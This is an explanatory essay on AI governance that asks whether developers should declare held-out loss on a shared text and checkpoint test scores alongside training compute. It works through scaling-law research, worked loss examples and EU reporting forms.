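# Declaring training loss and reference-checkpoint results alongside training compute

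## Training compute, loss and checkpoints: what the terms mean

In a declaration of training compute, an AI developer formally states how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model. Regulators and, potentially, treaty partners read it to get a rough idea of what the model can do, since they often cannot examine the model themselves. The count is useful for this because language models have generally become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. But compute is only an input, and two developers can use the same amount to train models with quite different abilities. Two other figures measure the model more directly: how well it predicts a text that every developer uses, and how it scores on agreed tests at fixed points during training.

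Suppose Developer A trains a language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developer B trains one with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Both declare training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). An official must judge from these declarations whether the models are about equally capable.

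### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains where the six comes from. Running one token through the model (the forward pass) takes about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations, which is multiplied by D for the full training run. For Developer A, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Developer B has half as many parameters and twice as many training tokens, so the estimate is the same.

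The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in the attention layers, which need more of it as the text gets longer. The omission usually makes little difference to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

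A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the running time, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reached (typically 20% to 60% for language models). Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

Sources also disagree about what to include in training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, leaves out experimental branches that the developer discarded and operations repeated only to save memory. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds* (a separate paper that shares its main title with the Commission study), would count only pre-training, the long first phase of training. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A and B could therefore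 declare the same number under different conventions but have done noticeably different amounts of computation.

### Next-token prediction and loss

In pre-training, a language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters so that this token would have received a higher probability. Loss, or more fully cross-entropy loss, measures how poor the predictions were:

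$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model assigned to the actual token at position t, given all the tokens before it. A lower loss is better, and a model that assigned every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Take a text that begins "The ferry" and continues with three tokens, "leaves", "at" and "noon":

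| Actual token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| leaves | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| at | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| noon | 1/8 | 2.079 |

The three values add up to 4.158, so the loss is 1.386 per token. With logarithms to base 2, the same loss is exactly 2 bits, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the model gave "noon" a probability of 1/2, the loss would be 0.924, and at 1/1000 it would be about 3.0, because the loss rises steeply as the probability given to the correct token nears zero. The loss is an average per token, so it also depends on how the developer's software splits text into tokens. Comparisons between developers therefore need a common unit such as bits per byte.

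Training loss is a model's loss on the text it is learning from. Developers monitor it throughout a run, but it is a poor figure to declare because a model that sees the same passages many times can partly memorise them, which lowers its training loss without a matching improvement on new text. Held-out loss avoids this problem because developers measure it on text kept out of training. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes held-out loss as a measure of how well the model has generalised.

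Training loss depends on the text as well as on memorisation. If a developer passes over its data only once, each passage is new to the model when the program computes the loss on it, so training loss stays close to held-out loss on the same kind of text. But A's and B's text would still differ. Boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, so a developer with a lot of boilerplate will report a lower loss for a model that may be no better. Held-out loss has the same problem if each developer draws the held-out text from its own collection.

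### Checkpoints, base models and post-training

A large pre-training run usually takes two to four months, and hardware fails throughout. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues put the interval between failures at about 30 minutes. Developers therefore save the model's parameters periodically so that they can resume after a crash. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. It is a working model, so the developer can load it, measure its loss and test it. Developer A's checkpoint at 5 trillion tokens, for example, is a 400-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the final amount.

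Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text well but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training turns it into the product people use, through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Post-training complicates the official's job because it can add a lot of ability with very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Heim and Koessler report estimates that enhancements of this kind can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The amount of compute used for post-training also varies. For Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning on example answers took perhaps 1% of the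 pre-training compute, according to a rough calculation in the Commission study. For DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, post-training took around 20% of the total compute budget. If A stopped at light fine-tuning and B ran a long course of reinforcement learning, their finished models could differ widely on mathematics or programming, even though post-training barely changed the declared compute totals.

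### Why rules use compute anyway

The case for compute is mostly practical. A developer knows the figure approximately before training starts, because reserving tens of thousands of chips takes planning. It is a single number and easy to calculate. The company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning the model's architecture or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a legal limit will get a weaker model if its methods otherwise stay the same. Heim and Koessler add that training runs with more compute cost more money. At their prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares most universities and small firms.

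In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs reached lower loss. Lower loss has tended to go with better performance on practical tasks.

Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute as a measure, still call it a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it correlates imperfectly with loss, as loss does with ability and ability with risk. Compute also doesn't measure the quality of the data or the methods. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, if B's training had taken place 18 months after A's, its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP with A's methods.

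In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. A year later the Commission study, which Heim co-wrote, said that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability had already weakened. It added that Heim and his co-authors would probably not have foreseen the shift towards post-training twelve months earlier. The study attributes the weakening partly to synthetic data and to letting models compute for longer while they answer. It also finds compute an unreliable guide to performance on any single task.

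Both works still recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, which seems right. But the filter does little to help the official compare the two declarations, since it has already picked out both A and B.

### What developers have to report now

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* with entries for parameters, amount of data, training time, compute and energy. Developers who sign the code fill in the form and, on request,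 give the EU's AI Office the entries meant for regulators. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code's safety chapter adds "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable points in a model's life, including during training. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it when he returned to office.

The *Model Documentation Form* has no field for a loss figure or for results at checkpoints. One field records the size of the held-out data used for validation and testing, but not the model's results on it. Another is for a description of the training process, and its sample answer mentions cross-entropy loss as the quantity that training reduces, without giving a value. The AI Office can obtain parameters, tokens and compute to two significant figures, which is enough to redo the 6ND calculation. National authorities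 get less detail, with a range for parameters and an order of magnitude for compute. A and B would both appear as "100B—500B" parameters and 10^25 FLOP. Only the amount of data would distinguish them, and the form allows developers to round that to one significant figure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are separate from EU law, so the lack of a field for loss or checkpoint results in the EU form doesn't show whether either statute requires them. Anyone drafting a declaration under those statutes should check their reporting provisions before treating such a field as new.

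### Two candidate additions

One candidate is loss on a shared held-out set: a single collection of text, kept out of every developer's training data, on which A and B both measure their models. Heim and Koessler include loss in a first-pass rating of possible regulatory metrics:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Verifiable by outsiders |
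|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium |
| Tests of ability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |

These grades are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and their text is less favourable to loss than their table. When they discuss how to adjust compute for better algorithms, they warn that test loss may seem to represent real-world impact better than compute does without actually doing so. Whether loss deserves its higher grade depends on how well it predicts ability among models trained with equal compute.

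The other candidate is a set of checkpoint probes, which are agreed tests that each developer runs on checkpoints taken at points the declaration's rules fix in advance. A and B would then each report a short series of scores from during training, all before post-training, alongside their identical compute totals.

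## What loss tells a reader that compute does not

A declared loss is useful if models trained with equal compute can reach different losses, and if the model with the lower loss tends to be more capable. The first condition is easy to show. The second holds well in some settings and fails in others, and most of the disagreement is about which settings those are.

### Three models from one compute budget

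In 2022 a DeepMind team trained over 400 language models to work out how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The team estimated E, A, B, α and β from its training runs. People usually call the equation the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained to test its conclusions.

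Since compute is about 6ND, a developer can hold it constant by cutting parameters and adding tokens in proportion. The loss still changes. Here is what the formula gives for three ways of spending about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with three sets of coefficients:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss, published coefficients | Loss, unrounded coefficients | Loss, refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
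| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 1.983 | 1.958 | 1.992 |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 1.958 | 1.953 | 2.031 |

With the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the predicted loss in the first row is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937.

The other two columns exist because the published values turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published curve fitted them badly. Rounding was partly responsible, because writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set of 10^11 tokens. The original team's settings also made its fitting program stop too early, as the team later confirmed. The refitted values are E = 1.8172,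 A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the 7-billion-parameter model has the highest predicted loss of the three, instead of the 280-billion-parameter model.

A later check by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), was more reassuring. It found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but refitting the formula under three readings of the paper did not meaningfully change the coefficients or the best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The true loss in the 7-billion-parameter row is still probably higher than shown because, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), curves fitted to runs with ordinary token ratios overestimate how much very long training helps.

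On the refitted curve, the best and worst splits differ in loss by only 0.057, or about 3%. But loss falls so slowly as compute grows that this small gap corresponds to a large difference in compute. On the same curve, a developer using about 20 tokens per parameter could match the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with roughly 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of what that model used. Matching the 280-billion-parameter model's loss would take a little over half of that model's compute. A reader can't tell this from the compute total alone, but one who also knows N and D can calculate it without a declared loss.

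Hoffmann and colleagues also made the first row's comparison with trained models. They compared Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) that used about the same compute. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.08. On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

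So a small difference in loss went with a large difference in scores. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data. The team put less weight on the perplexity result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

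### One curve for models of different sizes

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for the claim that loss predicts ability better than model size or compute does.

They point out that the claim isn't true by definition. A model with loss ℓ on the correct answer to a question gives that answer a probability of exp(−ℓ), so loss *on the answer* determines the chance of a correct response. But pre-training loss is an average over every token in a huge collection of documents, so it could fall because the model got better at predicting news reports, with no change on chemistry questions.

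Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on each checkpoint, covering six kinds of task in English and Chinese. They plotted the scores against training loss and calculated two correlations. Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently scores rise as loss falls, and Pearson's measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. For both, −1 is a perfect negative correlation.

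| Kind of task | English test | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese test | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Likeliest continuation of a scene | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
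| Examinations | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because loss falls and scores rise during any successful training run, so almost any two measures of progress will correlate strongly. The better evidence is that the points from all three models lay on the same curve for each test, even though the largest model was about 20 times the size of the smallest. Once a checkpoint's loss was known, the model's size added almost nothing to a prediction of its score.

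Finished models also fell largely on shared curves, as checkpoints taken partway through a run did. Du and colleagues tested this by training 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and using only the final version of each.

On MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, models of every size scored at the level of random guessing (about 25% on MMLU, whose questions have four options) until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Below that, scores began to climb. Other researchers had argued that such sudden improvements come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only when loss fell to about 2.2. A reader who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would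 therefore have had no basis for predicting the MMLU scores of models with a lower loss.

These results all came from one text corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture. The loss of 2.2 was measured on Du and colleagues' own four-to-one mixture of English and Chinese and averaged over tokens from their own tokenizer, so a regulator can't apply it to anyone else's model. They also read losses and scores off the graphs in Meta's paper on its LLaMA models. Those models mostly fell on a common curve of score against loss too, except for the largest one early in its training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss. But this compared LLaMA models only with each other, and they also shared most of a recipe (the data, architecture, tokenizer and training settings that a developer uses).

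### Predicting scores in two stages

If loss determines scores within a recipe, a developer can use small models to forecast a large model's scores, first predicting the loss from compute and then the scores from the loss. The standard version of this two-stage prediction comes from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text.

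Their first equation is the Chinchilla formula, rewritten in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. They assume that α and β are equal, which leaves a single exponent η:

$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

Their second equation turns loss into the average error rate on a group of tests:

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are constants that the developer estimates from smaller models. As loss falls, the error drops further below ε. A fall of ΔL in loss multiplies the distance below ε by exp(γΔL). If γ were 2, for example, the 0.057 difference in loss between the best and worst splits above would increase that distance by about 12%.

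Gadre and colleagues fitted both equations to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests. That model took about 20 times as much compute to train as all the models used in the fit combined. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value when the training data was RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's data, and by 0.14% and 2.94% for the other two training sets.

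The forecasts for single tests were much worse. For HellaSwag, they missed by between 26% and 82% of the true error rate, depending on the training data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found averages more reliable than individual tasks, where accuracy varied considerably from checkpoint to checkpoint, especially in small models. The accurate forecasts for the average also depended on including one fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the 0.05% error rose to 10.64%.

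The 17 tests were also a favourable selection. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This filter is reasonable for studying signal instead of noise, but it leaves out the harder tests, which are the ones a regulator is likely to care about.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. They also compared results on ten of the tests with those from another group's models. The trend looked different on three, even though both groups had trained on some of the same corpora. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, only one set of models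 improved steadily. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training corpus looked better.

I think the 39% is consistent with the findings of Gadre and colleagues, who had said that single tests were hard to predict. On some of the irregular tests, small models may not yet have reached the kind of threshold Du and colleagues describe. Still, a reader can't infer a score on a particular test from a declared loss unless someone has already shown that scores on that test change predictably with loss for similar models.

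### Equal loss, unequal ability

Irregular trends are one problem. Another is that two models can have the same loss and still differ in what they can do.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, set out to train models that had the same loss but performed differently on other tasks. They generated artificial text from known statistical rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to nearly that level. They then tested how well the models could be adapted to other tasks. Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones did better. Models also kept improving on the tasks when training continued after loss had levelled off. When they added a training objective meant to worsen performance on the tasks, they got models with the same loss but worse results.

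This proves that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, but it provides little evidence of how often models with equal loss differ in ability in practice. Most of the models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next token, and the largest had 730 million parameters. Liu and colleagues add that reaching the minimum loss on real, large-scale text currently takes too much compute.

They argue that training tends to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and that flatter models adapt better. This explanation has had mixed results. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, among fine-tuned models with matched loss, flatness didn't reliably predict which would score higher. The unequal results in the original experiment still stand, but asking developers to declare flatness as well wouldn't yet fix the problem.

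*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports similar mismatches in ordinary next-token models that differed in weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, some models with similar pre-training loss had different accuracy. In three of the five groups, some models did worse than others that had higher loss. On average, lower loss still went with better results.

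Fine-tuning doesn't always break the relationship, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pre-training loss predicted pass@k after fine-tuning, along an exponential curve. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The predictions were better for larger k, possibly because loss tracks whether a model can produce a correct answer at all, while post-training affects how reliably it does so on the first try.

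Declared loss can be more misleading for mixture-of-experts models. A developer can add experts, which increases the total number of parameters, without changing the number active for each token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), this lowered pre-training loss and improved results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but results on mathematical reasoning got worse past a certain size even as loss kept falling. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), however, reports a tight relationship between pre-training loss and test error at every level of sparsity (the share of experts left inactive). It also reports that sparser models gained less on some tasks from the same improvement in loss, and suggests that they may do worse because they do less computation per token when they answer. When a reader compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one, equal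 losses are weaker evidence of equal performance in mathematics than in factual recall.

Very small differences in loss also don't reliably show which model is better. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares three recipes for training a Qwen3.5 model, which differ only in learning rate and batch size. Their final losses were 2.4878, 2.4933 and 2.4958. The recipe with the lowest loss did not do best on any benchmark in the comparison, and each of the other two did best on some. I would treat differences of less than about 0.01 as ties. That threshold is rough and comes from a single comparison, but the gap of 0.018 between the first two rows of the Chinchilla table on the refitted curve is close enough to it to be a concern.

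### When compute predicts better than loss

Researchers at Apple have questioned whether the detour through loss is worth making. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they predicted accuracy Q on each of twelve benchmarks directly from compute:

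$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

A and α have different values for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average relative error of 1.96%. Two versions of two-stage prediction had errors of 6.67% and 6.35%, although they often fitted the smaller runs more closely. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the second stage magnifying mistakes made in the first. The exact advantage is uncertain, since another table in the paper lists the direct law's average error as 4.72%. The direction of the result still seems believable, which suggests that a reader who knows the recipe and has a series of smaller models trained with it can predict well from compute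 alone.

For someone reading a declaration, though, the comparison is less damaging to loss than it appears. Krajewski and colleagues were forecasting models that they treated as not yet trained, so they had to *predict* the loss before they could use it. A declarer has already trained the model and can measure its loss. That removes the first stage and its errors. (The loss in their two-stage methods was also a negative log-likelihood that earlier work had calculated on the correct answers to test questions, which may behave differently from loss on a general text.)

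An outside reader also usually lacks the series of smaller models from the same developer that made the direct law work. When Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4, a collection of web pages, the direct law still worked for general questions, but the models fell to about the level of chance on code and mathematics. The compute budgets were comparable, so a reader who judged the C4 models by the curve from the original mixture would have been badly wrong.

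### Same recipe or different recipes

This suggests that loss helps mainly when recipes differ or the reader doesn't know them. The two developers from the previous section, who both declared 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, are a useful test case.

Suppose both developers used the same recipe and it followed the refitted Chinchilla curve. Developer A's model would have a loss of 1.893, and Developer B's, with half the parameters and twice the tokens, 1.898. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded coefficients, the gap is less than 0.001. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, so the absolute values may be well off. But the official would learn almost nothing from a gap that small, and could have estimated it from the parameters and tokens anyway.

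Suppose that A and B measure their models on the same text, in the same units, and report losses 0.03 apart. The split between parameters and tokens can't account for that gap. If both developers reported honestly and neither model had seen the text, then one developer has better data, a better architecture or better training methods, at least for that kind of text. The official can learn this from the losses without seeing either training recipe, but could not have learned it from compute, parameters and tokens alone.

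There is some direct evidence that the developer with the lower loss has the more capable model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of different sizes trained with different strategies for stretching a limited supply of data. All the models fell on one curve when their average accuracy on five tests was plotted against validation loss in bits per byte, and on another when the plot showed how well they predicted the correct answers to harder tests. Loss was therefore a good guide to capability in this comparison, even though the data strategy varied.

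Other results weaken the case for loss. The mixture-of-experts models got worse at mathematics as their loss improved, and Lourie and colleagues found that the ranking of training corpora can depend on the validation text. Gadre and colleagues limit their own claim to models trained on the same data. None of these experiments made the comparison that would settle the matter for declarations, which is to match finished models from unrelated developers on compute and measure how much a reader's estimates improve once loss is available.

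I find the first half of the inference convincing. Within a known recipe, loss adds little beyond a check that the run went as expected. The second half seems likely to hold for averages over many tests, but is much less safe for mathematics, single tests or models with very different architectures. An official could reasonably use a declared loss to decide to examine B before A, but shouldn't conclude from it that B is safe to ignore.

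### Effective compute

Some people want to adjust the compute figure itself to account for differences between training recipes. Heim and Koessler define effective compute as the training compute a developer would have needed to reach a given performance without later algorithmic improvements.

Calculating effective compute requires a measure of performance, and loss on a fixed text is a common choice. Suppose an older recipe follows the refitted Chinchilla curve and reaches a loss of 1.974 with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with a newer recipe uses the same compute and reaches 1.94 on the same text, with the same tokenizer. The older recipe would need about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach that loss, so the new model's effective compute is about 3.9 times its actual compute. If the older recipe followed Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded coefficients instead, an equally large fall in loss would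 give a factor of about 2.9. Two honest developers could therefore report quite different figures for the same improvement because they used different baseline curves.

Effective compute based on loss therefore only restates the loss in units that people already use for thresholds, and it has every weakness discussed above. If a newer recipe lowers loss without improving the model's mathematics, effective compute still goes up. Heim and Koessler note that effective compute is harder to measure than training compute and that there has been little research on how fast algorithms improve. They rate effective compute about as good as training compute when loss is the performance measure.

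Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 safety policies both used effective compute to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies would test again once a new model was some multiple of effective compute ahead of the last one tested. Both have since revised those policies, so anyone borrowing the term for a declaration should check whether the current versions still use it, and with what measure of performance. It would be safer to ask for the raw loss and the FLOP count. A reader can use those to calculate effective compute against whatever baseline seems appropriate, but can't recover the loss from an effective-compute figure without knowing the developer's baseline.

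## Choosing the text on which loss is measured

A loss figure depends on the text as well as the model, so the declaration rules must specify the text. A developer could report its loss on the data it trained on, on text it held back from its own collection, on a public text that all developers use, or on a shared text that none of them could have trained on. Training loss is the easiest to report, and an unseen shared text gives the fairest comparison. Even that comparison only shows which model predicts the text better, and an official comparing two developers' declarations wants to know which model is more capable.

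### The developer's own training data

Every developer already has its final training loss. Readers can use it to check whether the run went smoothly, or to compare two models that one developer trained on the same data. It doesn't allow comparisons between developers, partly because of memorisation.

A model's expected loss on a kind of text is the sum of two quantities:

$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

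p stands for the true probabilities of the text and q for the model's. The entropy, H(p), is how unpredictable the text itself is, and equals the loss the model would have if its probabilities were exactly right. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A developer can measure only the sum of the two terms, even though just the second describes the quality of the model.

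Suppose A and B have equally good models, each with a loss of 1.9 on ordinary prose and 0.5 on boilerplate such as licence notices. If boilerplate makes up 10% of A's training data and 30% of B's, A will report a training loss of 1.76 and B will report 1.48. On a shared text, a gap of 0.03 would point to a real difference between their recipes, and this gap of 0.28 is about nine times as large. B could widen it by adding more boilerplate, without improving its model.

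### Text held back from the developer's own collection

Measuring loss on held-out text keeps memorisation from lowering the result, as long as the training data contains no copies of that text, but developers' held-out texts still differ in entropy.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained small models on three collections: FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational content), C4 (general web pages) and an uncopyrighted version of the Pile (a mixture of many kinds of text). They measured each model's loss on held-out text from all three, and from two collections that no model had trained on, RefinedWeb and SlimPajama. The models below each have 421 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens. They use Mamba, an architecture quite different from the transformers behind most language models. The last column is the average loss on the correct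 answers to five sets of test questions, so lower is better there too.

| Training data | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on RefinedWeb | Loss on SlimPajama | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.76 | 3.50 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 | 3.85 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

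If a different developer had trained each of these three models and declared loss on its own held-out text, the Pile model would have looked best, with a loss of 2.75 compared with 2.90 and 3.17 for the other two. But it did much worse than the FineWeb-Edu model on the test questions.

Loss on a company's own held-out text can be a poor guide even for choices within that company. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on the mixture-of-experts model of that name, describes how the company used held-out loss to choose its batch size and learning rate. To check the recommended batch size, Yandex trained one model with it for 2 trillion tokens and another with half of it, recalculating the learning rate. If the recommendation was right, halving the batch size shouldn't have helped, but the model trained with the smaller batch did better on ten benchmarks and worse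 on one, with no significant change on the other 48.

Yandex then ranked a set of models by loss and by average benchmark score, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

| Text used to measure loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If agreement means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 42% is below the 50% expected by chance. The 94% is partly circular, because Yandex had picked the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. Still, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tracked code models over training. Loss on a specially chosen validation set followed the models' task scores more closely than training loss or ordinary held-out loss did.

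Du and colleagues found that scores closely followed loss on their own training corpus, but they measured this across whole training runs. Yandex was probably ranking models of similar quality, where small errors can change the order. An official comparing two finished models with equal compute is doing something closer to what Yandex did.

### A shared public text

If A and B measure loss on the same text, its entropy is the same for both and drops out when the official subtracts one loss from the other:

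$$L_A - L_B = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_A) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_B)$$

Comparing models' losses on the same text requires a common unit, such as bits per byte. Researchers have made such comparisons for years. Gadre and colleagues, for example, measured all their models on held-out text from C4 by default, including those trained on other collections.

The subtraction shows fairly which model predicts the text better. How much that reveals about ability depends on what each model trained on. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied this with over 6,000 checkpoints. For each combination of data, architecture and tokenizer, they plotted loss on one text against loss on another, or against loss on test answers, and found that the points mostly followed a shifted power law:

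$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on the two texts, and E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach on each text. K and κ are constants that set the height and bend of the curve. With the right curve, a reader can convert a declared loss into an expected loss on test answers.

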